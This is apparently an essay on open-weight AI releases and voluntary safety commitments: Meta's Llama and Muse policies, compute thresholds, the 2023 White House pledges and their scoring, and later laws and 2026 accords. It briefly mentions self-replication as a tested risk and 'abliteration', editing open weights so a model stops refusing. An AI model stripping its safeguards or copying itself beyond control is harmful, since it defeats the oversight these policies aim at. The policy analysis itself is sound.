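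*Meta Releases Muse Spark Open* (AiSeek, 2026) notes that Meta had released a more capable model, Muse Wonder, three days earlier. Meta did not open that model's weights. It now releases the weights of smaller or older models and keeps those of its best model private. Zuckerberg had described a similar policy before July 2024, of opening some models but perhaps not others, and Mowshowitz said he could understand it. Llama 2 turned out to set a weaker precedent than Mowshowitz had feared, although Meta could change its policy again.

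### Where to stop

Mowshowitz didn't say in July 2023 where his limit should be. A year later he wrote that models at GPT-4's level were "essentially safe no matter what". Open models have since far surpassed that level. On GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions, GPT-4 scored about 39% when the test came out in late 2023. Muse Glimmer, which runs on a good home computer, scores 83.5% on the test's hardest part, according to Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026).

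No known catastrophe has followed. This counts against anyone who expected one soon after models passed GPT-4's level, but Mowshowitz had said only that models at that level were safe, not that the next ones would be deadly. He predicted that some later release would be dangerous and that tests like Meta's would probably miss the danger. Harmless releases can't refute that prediction, though each one makes a strict limit harder to defend.

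Some people would base the limit on the computing power used in training, which regulators can check before a release. Mowshowitz supported a California bill that would have imposed safety duties on developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Astral Codex Ten's *Asterisk/Zvi on California's AI Bill* describes this threshold as slightly above the computing power used to train any model that existed at the time. The largest Llama 3.1 model used 3.8 × 10^25 operations, a little over a third of the threshold. The governor vetoed the bill in September 2024.

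An earlier proposal with a much lower threshold would have let the government reject any model that was trained on more than a trillion tokens or scored 70% on the MMLU exam. Llama 2 would have qualified because Meta trained it on 2 trillion tokens. One critic objected that a model at that level was nowhere near causing a catastrophe. A defender answered that the threshold was deliberately low, since the government needs the power to refuse a model before it is dangerous.

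Such a margin makes sense because people can make a model more capable after its release. When Meta published the largest Llama 3.1 in July 2024, nobody knew a way to make it reason through problems at length without extensive training. By February 2025, a published set of only 1,000 worked examples was enough to train it to do so. A developer who tests a model on the day of release is therefore testing a weaker version than people will eventually have.

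*Thoughts on open source AI* proposes a limit that moves with the technology, under which open models would be safe enough as long as they stayed far enough behind the best closed ones and people used the closed ones to find and block attacks first. The gap is now a matter of months. In the first half of 2026, one observer still saw no open model that could match Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, five or six months after it had made coding agents much more useful.

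A lead of a few months over open models gives software defenders time to find security holes before those models help everyone else find them. Lambert is unsure how much of this cleanup people can manage, and finding a hole doesn't help until somebody fixes it. The same lead would help much less against a biological weapon, because developing and distributing a vaccine takes longer than sending out a software update.

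## The White House commitments and whether they were kept

In the White House commitments, seven companies promised to test, protect and report on their models. The commitments set no limit on what a company could release, so each company would still decide for itself whether a model was safe enough. The White House published the commitments on 21 July 2023 in a fact sheet, which AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) reproduces, and in a more detailed agreement, *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). The agreement is narrower than the fact sheet in ways that matter for Llama 2.

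### The eight promises

Two of the promises are listed under safety. The first was to red-team the companies' models with the help of independent experts. Under the agreement, testers should check whether a model makes it easier to develop or use biological, chemical or radiological weapons, helps people find or exploit security holes, or can copy itself. They should also test for bias and discrimination, and examine what the model can do when connected to other tools, including physical equipment. The second promise was to work towards sharing information with other companies and governments about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get round safeguards.

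On security, the companies promised to protect "proprietary and unreleased model weights" by giving access only to staff who needed it and watching for insiders who might steal them. They also promised to encourage outsiders to report flaws, for example by paying bounties.

The other four promises were meant to earn the public's trust. The companies would develop watermarks or similar ways to identify AI-generated sound and images, and publish a report on each major new model's limitations and safety test results. They would also prioritize research on societal risks such as bias and loss of privacy, and support AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change.

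The fact sheet mentions marking AI-generated "content" in general, but the agreement leaves out text, which is much harder to identify. The same week, as *AI #22* noted, OpenAI withdrew its detector of AI-written text because it was not accurate enough.

### Which models were covered

The promises that mention particular models apply only to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The agreement lists GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and the image generator DALL-E 2 as examples of models already at that frontier. This restriction applies to the five promises on red-teaming, weights, bounties, watermarks and public reports, so on the day the companies signed, those promises covered no model that the public could use.

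The commitments did not cover Llama 2, which was well behind GPT-4. Meta had still done much of what they asked, since it had already red-teamed the model and published a long paper about it.

It is less clear whether the agreement covered Meta's later models. If the "current" frontier meant the frontier in July 2023, the agreement probably covered the largest Llama 3.1 model, which was at least roughly as capable as GPT-4. If the frontier was supposed to move, the agreement would never cover a company that stayed behind the leader, however powerful its models became. The list of named models suggests that "current" meant July 2023.

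The White House changed the clause in September 2023, when more companies signed. The new wording covered any model more powerful than its developer's previous best (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*). That wording would have covered Llama 2, which was better than the first LLaMA.

The promise to protect unreleased weights was aimed at theft and leaks, such as the leak that put the first LLaMA online. It did not stop a company from publishing its own weights, even for a model in scope. In the fact sheet, the companies agree that weights should be released "only when intended and when security risks are considered". Meta intended to release Llama 2. It also had to consider the security risks, but the promise set no limit on how high they could be.

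Mowshowitz was pleased with the promise to guard model weights because he thought it was a step toward telling Meta that it may not release them. The promise did get Meta to agree that weights are worth guarding. But a company can guard its weights until release and then give them to everyone without breaking the promise.

### What people expected of the promises

Mowshowitz called the agreement "excellent news". He thinks voluntary agreement is almost always the best answer to a collective action problem, in which everyone would gain from restraint but anyone who holds back alone loses out. A company that delays a model for testing may lose customers to a rival that doesn't, but if they all promise to test, none has to fall behind. For this reason he doubted that the White House had forced the companies to sign, and he thought it important that Meta was among them.

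His praise was conditional on such an agreement having "the proper teeth". He admitted that the testing promise was several levels short of what was needed, but still rated six of the eight promises very good. He worried that the one on societal risks stressed bias and privacy without mentioning extinction. He dismissed the one on cancer and climate change as empty, reasoning that the companies would work on those problems if they could, with or without a promise.

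The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna objected to the choice of harms for the opposite reason. They think talk of future catastrophe distracts from damage AI is already doing, such as wrongful arrests and surveillance. They also objected to letting the companies regulate themselves.

The economist Robin Hanson expected the promises to reduce the pressure for further action. In Mowshowitz's account, Hanson thought politicians had felt that something must be done and could now say they had done it. Mowshowitz disagreed because the White House had said it was preparing an executive order and would seek legislation. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, called the promises a valuable first step in CNAS's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) but said they had to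 lead to binding rules.

Jeffrey Ladish also thought the agreement was a great start, but he thought it lacked a promise about what the companies would do if their testers found a capability that threatened human survival. The agreement requires a company to look for such dangers and report on them, but it doesn't require the company to hold the model back.

### How the companies scored

Wang and colleagues turned the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no questions, using the wording of the agreement. One question is whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats. Two researchers separately answered each question for 16 companies, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. They gave the same answer 75.6% of the time, and the whole team settled the rest.

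The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 25 points out of 30, and Apple, which signed only in July 2024, came last with 4. The seven original signatories averaged 69%. Their scores on each promise, as percentages, were:

| Promise | Amazon | Anthropic | Google | Inflection | Meta | Microsoft | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | 33 | 100 | 67 | 0 | 67 | 33 | 100 |
| Sharing information | 75 | 100 | 75 | 25 | 75 | 75 | 100 |
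| Protecting weights | 33 | 67 | 33 | 0 | 0 | 67 | 67 |
| Reports by outsiders | 50 | 100 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 100 | 100 |
| Marking AI content | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Public reporting | 86 | 100 | 86 | 43 | 71 | 71 | 71 |
| Societal risks | 75 | 50 | 100 | 50 | 75 | 75 | 75 |
| Society's challenges | 33 | 0 | 67 | 0 | 67 | 67 | 67 |
| All 30 questions | 67 | 80 | 77 | 37 | 67 | 73 | 83 |

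The 16 companies did worst at protecting model weights. Wang and colleagues give the average score as 17% in one place and 23% in another, only because they give Palantir zero in their text and full marks in their tables. Both figures are lower than the average for any other promise. The companies averaged 34% on encouraging outsiders to report flaws and 35% on red-teaming. Only Anthropic and OpenAI showed that they had tested for every kind of risk on the agreement's list.

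A zero means the researchers found no adequate public evidence that a company had kept its promise. It doesn't prove that the company broke it, because only the promise on public reporting required companies to publish anything. A company may have good reasons not to disclose how it guards its weights. But at least one company had disclosed each of the security measures in question, so the others could probably have said more. Meta's zero is less worrying than it looks because Meta was giving away the weights of its best models at the time, although it still had to protect them until release.

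Some of the high scores mean little too. Companies that made no sound or image models got the full score for marking AI-generated sound and images. The researchers also gave companies credit for a helpful step even if they did something else that undermined it. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

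A bigger problem is that nobody knows what the companies would have done without the agreement. Mowshowitz noticed in 2023 that they were mostly publishing reports on their models already, so a company could score well by carrying on as before. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies report after six months on what they have done about each promise, which would help show whether they had changed anything.

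Sharing information with the government is a better test, since it required something new. Only Anthropic and OpenAI passed. They signed agreements giving model access to the US AI Safety Institute, which didn't exist in July 2023. Still, the promise may have mattered less than the government's decision to create an institute that could do the testing.

An earlier check by *MIT Technology Review*, a year after the signing, had similar results. All of the seven original companies except Inflection replied to its questions. According to Wang and colleagues, the magazine found progress on red-teaming and watermarks but less evidence of information sharing.

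The Frontier Model Forum became a working organisation, though Mowshowitz had thought it might turn out to be just talk. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. It has published technical reports on how to put safety frameworks into practice. Its six members were the six highest scorers, averaging 74% compared with 41% for the other ten companies. Membership largely decided the answer to one of the 30 questions, but that accounts for only about 3 points of the gap. The members also have the most staff and money for this work, so the forum may have had little to do with the rest of the gap.

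### From promises to laws

The first evidence went against Hanson's prediction. In September 2023 eight more companies signed: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) described the promises as a "bridge to government action". On 30 October President Biden signed an executive order on AI that required developers to tell the government about models trained with more than 10^26 operations and to share the results of their safety tests.

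President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, but nobody revoked the weaker, voluntary promises.

Ladish got part of what he wanted at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen companies, including Meta, promised to define the level at which a risk would become intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep the risk below that level. But each company chose its own level and would judge for itself whether a model had reached it.

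California made some of these promises binding. A year after vetoing the earlier safety bill, its governor signed a narrower one, SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026. Large developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations must publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents to the state, or face fines of up to $1 million per violation. The framework has to cover the security of "unreleased model weights", so companies can still choose to publish their weights, as they could under the 2023 promise. New York's governor signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025, to take effect on 1 January 2027. Also in December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, though an executive order can't repeal them.

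The European Union went further, and since August 2025 its AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to document them. If a model poses "systemic risk", which is presumed above 10^25 training operations, the developer must also test it for dangers, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. The Act lets the European Commission fine developers from August 2026, up to 3% of their worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

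None of these thresholds would cover a model like Llama 2. A common estimate of training compute is six operations per parameter per token. For the largest Llama 2, that gives 6 × 70 billion × 2 trillion, or about 8.4 × 10^23 operations, roughly a twelfth of the European threshold. The largest Llama 3.1 is above the European threshold but below the American ones.

These laws fit Mowshowitz's view that voluntary promises prepare the way for binding ones, since the laws and the promises have many of the same requirements. They are weaker evidence that the promises caused the laws, because the European Commission had proposed its act in 2021, two years before the companies made the promises. Hanson's prediction was more accurate for Congress, which had not made the promises law by the autumn of 2026, but Congress might well have failed to act even without them.

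The new laws also make it hard to say whether the 2023 promises still apply. The companies intended to keep them until regulations on "substantially the same issues" came into force. The agreement doesn't specify how much overlap is enough, or whether a state law counts.

### The pledges of 2026

On 29 September 2026 Trump announced another voluntary agreement with AI companies. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* calls it the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, signed it, but Amazon and Microsoft, two of the 2023 signatories, did not. The companies promised to set up internal controls, have an outside auditor check them and create a board committee to review the results.

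The Biden White House wrote in 2023 that managing the risks of AI "will require new laws, rules, oversight, and enforcement". The 2026 accord says only that "it may make sense" to turn its steps into law over time. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that Trump praised the companies for policing themselves and promised on the same day not to limit AI's development. This is much closer to what Hanson had predicted, with a voluntary agreement replacing regulation. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center, which studies the internet and society, argued that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks.

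Rugaber and colleagues also note that OpenAI had halted the release of a new model over safety concerns the day before the accord. So a company can sometimes act on bad test results without a law requiring it. But outsiders can't count on this if the same company runs the tests and decides how to respond.

Unlike the 2023 promises, the accord includes outside checking with dates attached. According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, the six companies agreed to form an internal safety team, hire an auditor and announce a plan for technical controls by 31 December. They are to have minimum standards for those controls by 31 January 2027, and will aim to hold a first meeting of the board committee by then. Anyone can check whether a company has hired an auditor by a given day, unlike whether it has kept a promise to "work toward" sharing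 information. However, the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, and none of the dated steps requires a company to publish the auditors' findings.

The companies will also be paying the people who check them. Mowshowitz had warned about this in *AI #22* while discussing who should fund safety research. He compared it to credit rating agencies, which took money from the firms whose products they rated and so had a reason to overstate their safety. He thought this had helped cause the 2008 financial crisis, and he wanted other funders to pay for evaluations of AI models.

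On 9 November 2026 a different group signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, at a meeting hosted by President Macron of France. Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI and several European companies signed it. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Google, Meta, the United States and China did not. Stanciuc counts six countries and ten companies as signatories, while Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine countries, including Britain and Japan, and nine companies.

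Like the 2023 agreement, the Paris text asks developers to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks. Developers also promise to support independent testing "where appropriate", which leaves them plenty of room to refuse. The declaration sets no shared limits on risk, and CeSIA, a French safety group, said it lacked teeth.

Unlike the White House agreement, this one deals directly with models whose weights are public. The developers acknowledge the risk that people will remove a model's safeguards, including by "abliteration", which alters the weights so that the model stops refusing requests. They also say the benefits of open weights should be preserved. Mistral and Hugging Face, which both publish open models, were willing to sign, so the clause alone doesn't explain why Meta didn't.

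The developers who signed also promised that they would be able to shut down models "within their control". Once a model's weights are public, its developer does not control the copies other people have downloaded, so the promise does not cover them.
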